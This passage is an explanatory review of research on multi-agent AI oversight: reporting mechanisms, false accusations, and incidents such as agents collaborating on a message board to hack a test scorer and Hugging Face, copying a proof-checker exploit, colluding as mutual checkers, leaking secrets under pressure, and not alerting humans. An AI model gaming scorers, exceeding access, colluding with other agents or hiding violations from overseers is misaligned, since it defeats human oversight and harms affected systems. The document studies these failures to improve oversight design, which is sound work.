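- *Fishery.* Between 4 and 20 agents harvest fish from a lake. The stock grows back, but it can collapse if they take too much. The rules require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

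Half of the agents in each simulation were misaligned. In some simulations, Ye and Steinhardt had fine-tuned the misaligned agents on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments, and the other agents on good advice and secure code. In the rest, they gave the misaligned agents one of three prompts. The first told them to win at all costs, the second added a hint that they could use the enforcement system to eliminate competitors, and the third explicitly told them to eliminate competitors by filing reports. All the agents in the main experiments were versions of Qwen3-Next-80B. Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt ran each setting with 8 random seeds.

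Any agent could report another. Under the simplest mechanism, a single report permanently removed its target. Another model, GPT-5 mini, later judged which agents had broken a rule. A report counted as accurate if its target was one of them and false otherwise.

The fine-tuned misaligned agents broke the rules much more often than the others. A much larger share of their reports in the marketing and chatbot environments was also false, although nobody had trained or told them to misuse reports. Some explained in their reasoning that they were reporting an agent because its product competed with theirs. A few sent private messages to threaten competitors or persuade other agents to report someone. In the fishery, though, most of their reports were accurate. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern with another model, GPT-OSS-120B.

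In the marketing and chatbot environments, agents with the "win at all costs" prompt filed only slightly more false reports than compliant agents. When given a hint about eliminating competitors, they filed nearly as many false reports as the fine-tuned agents. In the fishery, even agents with the mildest prompt filed far more false reports than the fine-tuned agents.

Removing every reported agent therefore worked badly. With fine-tuned agents, it removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators in the marketing and chatbot environments. With prompted agents in the fishery, it removed most of the agents within three rounds because of false reports.

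### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared this simple mechanism with four alternatives. They kept the same penalty, removal, and varied how the system dealt with reports:

| Mechanism | What happens after a report |
|---|---|
| Naive | The system removes the target. |
| Checked | A small model looks at the target's last three rounds, and the system removes the target if the model finds a clear violation. |
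| Backfire | As in Checked, but the system removes the reporter if the small model rejects the report. |
| RepVote | The reporter's reliability score counts towards a total for the target. When the total reaches a threshold, the small model checks the target, and the scores of everyone who reported it go up or down. |
| EscRepVote | As in RepVote, but each further false report lowers the reporter's score by more than the last. |

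Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of violators each mechanism had removed (the true-positive rate) and the share of compliant agents it had removed (the false-positive rate). At the same true-positive rate, the best mechanism had half the false-positive rate of Naive.

The table below shows how well each mechanism distinguished violators from compliant agents during the simulations. The measure is the area under the curve of true positives against false positives, divided by the area for random removal. A value of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and higher values are better.

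| Environment and misaligned agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, "win at all costs" | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, explicit instruction | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
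| Chatbots, "win at all costs" | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, explicit instruction | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, "win at all costs" | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, explicit instruction | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

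EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Backfire did best when the prompts encouraged false reports, because it removed agents for filing them. But it also removed compliant agents that had made an honest mistake in a report or whose correct report the small model had rejected. With fine-tuned chatbots, Backfire did worse than random removal. A designer who doesn't know what kind of misaligned agents to expect would probably be better off with EscRepVote.

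Small differences in the table may be due to chance. When Ye and Steinhardt reran EscRepVote with four seeds instead of eight, its value for marketing with fine-tuned agents was 3.40 rather than 2.76.

### Why escalating penalties helped

If the system checks each report separately, a false accuser can try as many times as it likes. Suppose the small model wrongly confirms 10% of false reports, independently each time. Ten false reports against a compliant agent then have a 65% chance of getting it removed. The accuser loses nothing when the model rejects a report, and the system has to run another check for every attempt.

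RepVote limits these attempts. If an agent has filed $v$ reports that the small model confirmed and $u$ that it rejected, its reliability is

$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+u}.$$

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3, which is also the threshold for a check, so its first report is enough to trigger one. If the model rejects that report, the agent's reliability falls to 1/2, and it can no longer trigger a check with a single report.

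However, an agent can launder its reputation by mixing true and false reports. With two confirmed reports for every rejected one, its reliability returns to 2/3 each time. EscRepVote prevents this by counting the first rejected report three times, the second six times, the third nine times, and so on:

$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+3(1+2+\dots+u)}.$$

After 20 confirmed and 10 rejected reports, an agent has a reliability of 67% under RepVote, but only 12% under EscRepVote. To reach 67% under EscRepVote, it would need 330 confirmed reports instead of 20. Counting every rejected report three times would be less effective, because an agent could stay at 67% forever with six confirmed reports for each rejected one.

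Unlike Backfire, EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report. An honest agent that makes a mistake loses influence but can recover. EscRepVote also used less computation for checks than Checked in 8 of the 12 settings, but 71% more in the worst case.

These calculations assume that an agent keeps the same mix of true and false reports. They don't cover agents that adapt their reports to their current score or coordinate their accusations. A newcomer's high starting score could also be a weakness in an open system. An agent that had ruined its reputation could rejoin under another name and be trusted again, whereas newcomers in the token scheme start with no tokens.

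### Why misaligned agents told the truth in the fishery

Ye and Steinhardt attribute the accurate reports in the fishery to self-interest. Overfishing reduces everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report overfishers specifically. A marketing agent, by contrast, benefits from the removal of any competitor, whether or not that competitor follows the rules.

A higher share of violators probably doesn't explain the difference. In a sample of transcripts, GPT-5 mini flagged 55% of the agents in the fishery and 56% in the chatbot competition, where the misaligned agents filed many more false reports. Better evidence might partly explain it, since agents in the fishery could see everyone's catch, while a chatbot saw only its last opponent's answer. But showing marketing agents more of their competitors' posts did not noticeably reduce false reports.

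If Ye and Steinhardt are right, a designer may be able to make reports more accurate by changing what agents gain from reporting. In the payment example, A would have less reason to falsely accuse B if it didn't receive B's work or budget after B was removed. A would have more reason to report real violations if those violations reduced a budget that A shared.

### Rational agents and language models

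The token scheme, planted violations and peer prediction all depend on agents responding to incentives. Ye and Steinhardt's experiments only partly support the assumption that agents do.

The fine-tuned agents often acted like the selfish agents of economic theory. They found a way to benefit from false reports without being told to, and mostly told the truth when it benefited them. But the prompted agents in the fishery made false accusations even when accurate ones would probably have benefited them more. False reporting also didn't change much with the number of agents, although removing one of 63 competitors should help an agent less than removing one of 15. This might be because false reports had no downside and so were worth making in either case, or because the models weren't sophisticated enough to adjust.

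The compliant agents filed honest reports without any payment, although the theory predicts that a purely selfish agent would leave this work to others. But in early trials of the chatbot competition, agents rarely thought of reporting even obvious violations, so Ye and Steinhardt added a reminder to consider it.

The experiments also didn't test whether penalties deter false reports. Agents read in their instructions that a report might get its target banned, but they read nothing about reliability scores and never learned whether a check had confirmed their reports. RepVote and EscRepVote therefore worked by ignoring unreliable agents rather than by giving them a reason to be honest. It is still unknown whether language models would report more honestly if tokens or scores were at stake.

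The simulations simplify real deployments in other ways too. Language models played the users, and no new agents could join. Agents didn't learn who had reported them, so they couldn't retaliate. GPT-5 mini's judgements matched a stronger model's for 81% to 89% of agents, but it missed 20% to 24% of the violators that the stronger model found. Ye and Steinhardt also didn't test agents that try to deceive the small model that checks reports. If a misaligned agent could get false reports confirmed, its reliability score would rise with each one.

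## What do language-model agents do when they see others break rules?

Ye and Steinhardt's chatbot agents rarely thought of reporting even obvious violations until they were reminded to consider it. Reporting is the last of four steps, and an agent can fail at any of them. If agent B makes an unapproved payment, agent A has to notice the payment, recognise it as a violation, refuse to do the same, and tell someone who can stop B.

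An agent that recognises a danger may still fail to avoid it. *Ces agents IA repèrent le piège… puis tombent quand même dedans* (Techno-Science) describes a 16-day experiment with 80 agents in eight virtual worlds. The researchers planted malicious instructions in material the agents read. Some agents recognised the danger and even warned their neighbours, but kept interacting with the material themselves.

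### The Hugging Face incident

The largest field case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and break into a program through one specified weakness. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found traces of other agents in a software store they all used. They began to leave each other messages there.

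METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the incident. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the agents involved aimed to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

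The agents could easily see what the others were doing, because the others announced it on the board. Many also recognised it as a violation. In a sample of only 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often acknowledged that they or others were doing something unintended, and found none that thought the attack was part of the task.

Very few agents refused to join the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew on 11 July, over 90% soon took part. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes a single agent that declined entirely, after judging another agent's uploads malicious. A second agent kept using Hugging Face credentials but chose not to restart or delete machines, which it considered a huge ethical risk.

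Agents did occasionally restrain each other. One considered using email credentials it had found on a compromised system to ask the owner of a private dataset for access, and it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent went by the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials for the attack, so an agent that enforces one rule may also take a leading part in breaking another.

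Agents also developed their own rules on the board, such as a "hold", which meant that others should leave a shared resource alone. One agent noticed that many others were ignoring a hold and decided to respect it anyway, so agents that see a violation don't always commit one themselves. These rules could be very weak, though. In one case, an agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none of them did.

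### Did the agents join because others had?

Participation rose from about 20% to 90% after one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. At that point the agents learned from the board about a new opportunity and also saw an example to follow, so the increase can't be attributed to peer pressure alone.

The agents' stated reasons also point to their own goals. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

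| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to inspect these classifications in detail. The classifications also don't include "others are doing it" as a motive, so they can't show how many agents reasoned that way.

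Finally, nearly all the agents were copies of one model, and many faced the same problem, so each might have made the same choice if it had found the opportunity alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that the example of peers seems to have spread the behaviour, but that it is not yet clear how strong this effect is.

### Why no agent alerted a human

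METR ran a classifier over all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts to look for agents that considered alerting humans or reporting the activity outside the group. It found between three and six, or less than 0.5%. None of them went on to alert anyone. According to the AI model that analysed these cases, there were three main explanations:

- *Reporting was not their task.* One agent wondered whether to report some exposed credentials and decided that this wasn't its job.
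- *They saw no easy way to do it.* One noted that it had no user to notify. Agents that made such remarks did not search for another route.
- *They treated the board as the authority.* One agent saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it sent this call to the message board.

The classifier may have missed some cases, but even if it missed half, only about a dozen of the 1,300 agents would have considered alerting a human, so the main finding doesn't depend on a very accurate classifier. The reasons are less certain because they come from so few cases. The investigators also had to rely on an AI analyst that could make mistakes, and some agents had altered parts of their transcripts.

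The figures also can't show how often agents join the group, because OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board. That search would miss an agent that noticed the others' activity and stayed away.

Training may also have contributed. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in some cases, so they may have taken requests on the board as instructions. METR did not investigate this explanation.

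### What happened when agents could file complaints

*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had to prove 71 mathematical statements. The agents could use a public board, private messages, a shared library of accepted proofs and a feedback system for reporting bugs and concerns. Their instructions required proofs to be genuine.

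After about an hour, when the agents had solved 37 problems, one of them found a flaw that made the checking program accept fake proofs. The program put every accepted proof in the library, where other agents found and copied the trick. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes DeepMind's account that the trick spread through the group in 27 minutes. By then, the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

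The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports how the agents divided:

- 62% never noticed the cheating.
- 24% objected to it.
- 9% cheated and dismissed the rules.
- 5% refused at first but cheated later.

Most of the agents did not notice the cheating, even though the evidence was in a library they could all read. Of the 38 that noticed, 24 objected and 14 cheated. If all the objectors refused from the start, then 5 of the 29 agents that initially refused, or about one in six, changed their minds. DeepMind attributes such changes to competitive pressure, since each fake proof left the honest agents one fewer problem to solve.

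The agents that objected checked suspicious proofs, warned others, filed complaints and proposed better checks. According to tbreak, they still could not stop the cheating because they had no tools to enforce the rules. Their complaints were of little use unless someone acted on them within 27 minutes.

| | Hugging Face incident | DeepMind experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | mostly one internal OpenAI model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
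| Who noticed | agents that used the board | 38% of agents |
| Who joined | over 90% of the 533 active agents | 37% of those who noticed |
| Route for reports | none that the agents saw | a feedback system |
| Who objected or reported | none alerted a human | 63% of those who noticed |
| Effect on the violation | none | none in time |

This comparison suggests that a reporting channel helps, but can't prove that it does. The two groups ran on different models and had different tasks. The HF agents could gain much more by cooperating, while the DeepMind mathematician agents competed for problems. The DeepMind agents also read each other's messages, so one early objection may have prompted many of the others.

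Agents can also act against a violator without outside authority, especially if the violation damages their own work. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes a team with one saboteur, called F. The coordinator wrote a program that restored F's script whenever F changed it, while another agent kept a timestamped record. F caused the most concern when it was the team's auditor, because it could then use its authority to alter everyone's code.

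### How teammates' behaviour affects an agent

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of a peer's example from the effects of the other things that changed in the Hugging Face incident. In *Peer pressure works on AI agents*, Laurmaa (2026) describes one that he and his colleagues ran at the security company Check Point. They asked an agent built on an unnamed frontier model to write a report for a finance team. The report required a file in a folder that the agent was not allowed to open. To follow the rule, the agent had to say that it was blocked and ask for help.

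Before each step, the agent read updates from ten teammates on a shared board. The researchers had written all the updates in advance, which let them repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. They had also adjusted the task so that the agent would open the folder about half the time.

They first had the teammates argue for breaking the rule. The agent opened the folder in 33% of runs without such arguments, and less often with them:

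| What the teammates did | Share of runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| made no argument | 33% |
| returned to an earlier favour and asked for one back | 17% |
| insisted that the restriction was gone and that several of them had read the file | 11% |
| argued that the benefits outweighed the cost | 9% |

The teammates had far more influence when they changed their own behaviour without asking the agent for anything. They first promised to follow the rule, and later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the folder. One such reversal raised the violation rate from 33% to 48%. The starting rate was slightly higher in the main experiment, for which @IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた* reports violation rates of 44% with no reversals, 74% with four and 98% with eight.

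The agent did not report this influence. It broke the rule more than 400 times after at least one teammate had reversed, and never gave a teammate's behaviour as a reason. In about 90% of these cases, it gave no explanation when it opened the file. In the others, it cited an unverified message that the restriction no longer applied.

These results concern one model in one scenario, and the researchers deliberately picked a task on which the model's behavior was split. A model that almost never opens the folder might hardly react to eight reversals. The 98% figure therefore shows that peers can have a very large effect, but not how large that effect usually is.

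Other experiments also show big differences between models. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports on tests by the company AE Studio, in which coding agents had to repair a pricing service while keeping a token secret. On a forum, 24 other agents offered the solution in return for the token and required newcomers to run an untrusted script. Over 181 trials, agents gave away the token in 15% and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on an ordinary forum. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in its 50 trials.

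Direct requests worked on some of these agents, although they had backfired in Check Point's experiment. This may be because AE Studio's forum offered something the agents needed, while Check Point's teammates mostly offered arguments. Differences between the models could also explain the different results.

### A sign that the rule has changed, or permission to break it?

An agent might copy its teammates in breaking a rule because it thinks the rule no longer applies. Or it might know that the rule still applies but find breaking it more acceptable because others have. A designer who adds a clear notice that the rule is still in force would solve only the first problem.

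Suppose the finance agent starts with a 10% belief that someone has lifted the restriction. It assumes that a teammate is three times as likely to open the folder if the restriction has been lifted, treats the teammates as independent, and learns nothing from those that haven't opened it. By Bayes' rule, seeing one teammate open the folder raises its belief to 25%, seeing four raises it to 90%, and seeing eight raises it to 99.9%. An agent that reasoned carefully in this way could produce a pattern much like Check Point's without conforming for its own sake.

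However, the teammates may all be copies of one model that made the same mistake. If so, eight reversals are no stronger evidence than one, and the agent should stay at 25%. It could also ask whether the restriction still applied, which would be much safer than guessing from others' behaviour.

Check Point's results don't fit this explanation perfectly. When teammates said outright that the restriction was gone and that several of them had read the file, violations fell to 11%. An agent that was only looking for evidence should have become more willing to open the folder, unless the insistence made it suspicious, which is possible because developers train models to resist manipulation.

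Models can also go along with a group against their own conclusions. *Frontier models cave to peer pressure* describes a study from Waterloo with 22,500 trials on reasoning, programming and conversation tasks. The researchers told a model that other AI models had agreed on an answer that was wrong. The model worked out the correct answer in its private reasoning and then submitted the wrong one. Two named peers were enough to cause this. The study concerns facts rather than rules, but its results make it less likely that agents follow others only because they have learned something from them.

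There is little evidence on whether seeing a violation can deter an agent, because the violators in these cases mostly went unpunished. One suggestive example comes from the Hugging Face incident, where an agent tried to force its own environment to restart and never returned. Others warned the board not to repeat the attempt, and the agents became much more cautious. They were reacting to a technical failure, but a visible punishment might have a similar effect. An experiment could test this by revoking the access of the finance agent's teammates after they open the folder.

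### When two agents check each other

If agents tend to follow each other's example, two agents that check each other's work might both learn to stop checking. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* reports an experiment by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang, who gave pairs of agents a series of ten tasks. After each task, the agents had to judge each other's work, and correct judgements earned both of them points. They were allowed to accept a result only after reading the complete log of how their partner had produced it, and had to reject it if any of the log was missing.

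The researchers designed the experiment so that agents could not both follow this rule and earn the reward. The average log was 5,289 characters long, but an agent could send at most 1,000 characters per turn. The agents solved 85% to 94% of the tasks correctly, so an agent that accepted a result without reading the log would break the rule even though the result was usually correct.

Across ten models, both agents broke the rule in 66% of rounds, and did so at least once in 94% of the series. How they came to break it varied by model. In 90% of trials with Gemini-3.7-Flash, the agents openly agreed to accept each other's work. With GPT-5.6-Luna, most often (62.5%) one agent broke the rule and earned the reward, and then the other followed. With Claude-Opus-4.6, both agents usually (68%) decided to ignore the rule without discussing it.

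Only the second pattern clearly involves learning from another agent's violation. In the third, the agents would probably have broken the rule anyway. A high rate of joint violations is therefore poor evidence of peer influence unless researchers also test what each agent does alone.

All three patterns have the same result for monitoring. A manager who sees two agents approve each other's work would take this as evidence that each had checked the other's work, when neither had. Letting agents attach the full log would remove this particular temptation.

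### Pressure from people in charge

Agents also break rules when nobody else has done so, because someone with authority asks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, measured this with a benchmark called MAC-Bench. They turned laws, security standards and company policies into 847 rules and created 4,128 scenarios in which breaking a rule makes a task easier. For example, an agent preparing a salary report might get a message from the chief executive demanding it at once. A program or another language model then checks the full record of the agents' actions.

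The researchers tested 12 models in AutoGen, a framework where a coordinator divides the work among several agents. Under combined pressure from authority and urgency, GPT-5 completed 98.2% of the tasks but had a compliance rate of only 35.2%. The compliance rate is the share of applicable rules that the agents followed, with serious rules counting for more. Claude 3 had the highest compliance, at 52.1%, and DeepSeek-V3 had 19.8%. These models are now old, and their successors may perform differently.

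Of the single types of pressure, authority lowered compliance the most, by an average of 49 percentage points across six models, compared with 35 for urgency and 29 for emotional appeals.

How the agents worked together also seemed to matter. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-4o in four frameworks:

| Framework | Organisation | Tasks completed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | one agent that alternates between reasoning and acting | 88.5% | 72.1% |
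| ChatDev | several agents that debate decisions | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| MetaGPT | several agents with fixed roles and procedures | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| AutoGen | a coordinator that delegates work | 96.8% | 38.5% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute AutoGen's low compliance to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent looks after its own part of the task and none considers the rules as a whole. This is plausible but untested, because the frameworks differ in many ways and the benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent noticed another's violation. Having several agents can't fully explain the low compliance, since ChatDev's agents followed the rules almost as well as the single agent did. Debate may have made violations easier to notice before anyone acted.

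In real organisations, superiors and peers will often apply pressure at the same time. *“승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* (2026), in the Korean newspaper 서울신문, reports on a study that combined both kinds of pressure. Researchers from NYU Abu Dhabi, McGill and elsewhere gave six models 3,360 tasks in 16 simulated workplaces. In some, another agent recommended skipping a safety procedure, the model remembered earlier exceptions, or a superior told it to act first and get approval later.

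Without any of these influences, the agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of cases. The rate was 60.1% with two of them and 50.3% with all three. As in Check Point's experiment, more pressure did not always lead to more violations. These three figures don't show how much of the increase came from the other agent's advice alone.

### Finding out who is responsible

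An agent that wants to report a violation needs to know who committed it. On the Hugging Face board, agents chose their own names and could post under any name. One admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and caused an unwanted reaction. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 had published a key, and they had sent 429 signed messages.

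A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever held the key, but not which agent or model that was. The signature also helped only if the reader checked it. METR found one agent that considered checking a signature but decided it looked right and ran the script that came with it.

Agents may also be wrong about which models they are working with, or whether they are working with any. In the Waterloo study, the "other models" were only names in the prompt. In Check Point's study, the teammates were scripts, and messages from agents that had really broken the rule had about the same effect. An attacker could therefore influence an agent by inventing peers that had all decided to ignore a rule.

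Human investigators had trouble with names too. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of one of the agents' projects, and only learned on its third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent. PHASEONE was one of the most important coordinators on the board. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it.

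Still, holding this one agent responsible for the attack would be misleading. An earlier agent had asked others to look for Hugging Face credentials, another found them and discovered a way in, and a third gained deeper access and began to assign work. Several hundred more then took part. A complete log could show what each agent did without showing how much each contributed to the outcome.

Investigators can sometimes estimate this contribution across many runs. In Check Point's experiment, the agent broke the rule in 44% of runs without reversals and 98% of runs with eight, so at least 55% of the violations in the second group (54 of every 98) would not have happened without the reversals. But nobody can tell whether a particular violation was one of these, and the agent's explanation doesn't help. Check Point recommends recording which messages each agent received, from whom and in what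 order, so that investigators can at least identify the possible influences.

### What channels and instructions can change

Forbidding violations was not enough in these cases. The Hugging Face agents knew which method they had to use, DeepMind told its agents to submit only genuine proofs, and Zhao and colleagues put a compliance charter in every agent's instructions. A rule about an agent's own conduct also doesn't cover what it should do when another agent breaks the rule. Some of the Hugging Face agents recognised a violation but concluded that reporting it was not their job.

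A designer could explicitly give agents this job and tell them where to send reports. The evidence for this is promising but indirect, because none of these experiments varied only the reporting channel. A better test would use one model and one task, and compare agents with no channel, agents with a channel, and agents with both a channel and instructions to use it. It should also vary whether a report stops the violator, since DeepMind's objectors might have persuaded more of the others if their complaints had worked.

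Asking agents directly may reveal more than waiting for them to report. In AE Studio's tests, only 8 of the 43 agents that gave away the token told their users about it unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked. Agents volunteered 15 of the 117 cases in which they had run the script, and admitted 109 when asked. These agents were reporting on themselves and had no apparent reason to expect a penalty. It is unclear whether they would be as open about other agents' violations, or about violations they had tried to hide.

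The overseer should ask an agent what it did and saw, because its explanation of why it acted may leave out the main cause. In the payment example, the overseer could ask A every hour whether any payment lacked approval and compare the answer with the bank's statement.

A daily review is also too slow if B's example can influence A and C within minutes. Check Point recommends controlling access outside the model, so that an agent can't open a forbidden folder whatever its teammates do. It also recommends raising an alarm when several agents break the same rule within a short time. For rules that software can't enforce directly, a report could trigger a freeze on B's payments until someone has checked them. A false report would then delay B's payments rather than remove B from the deployment.
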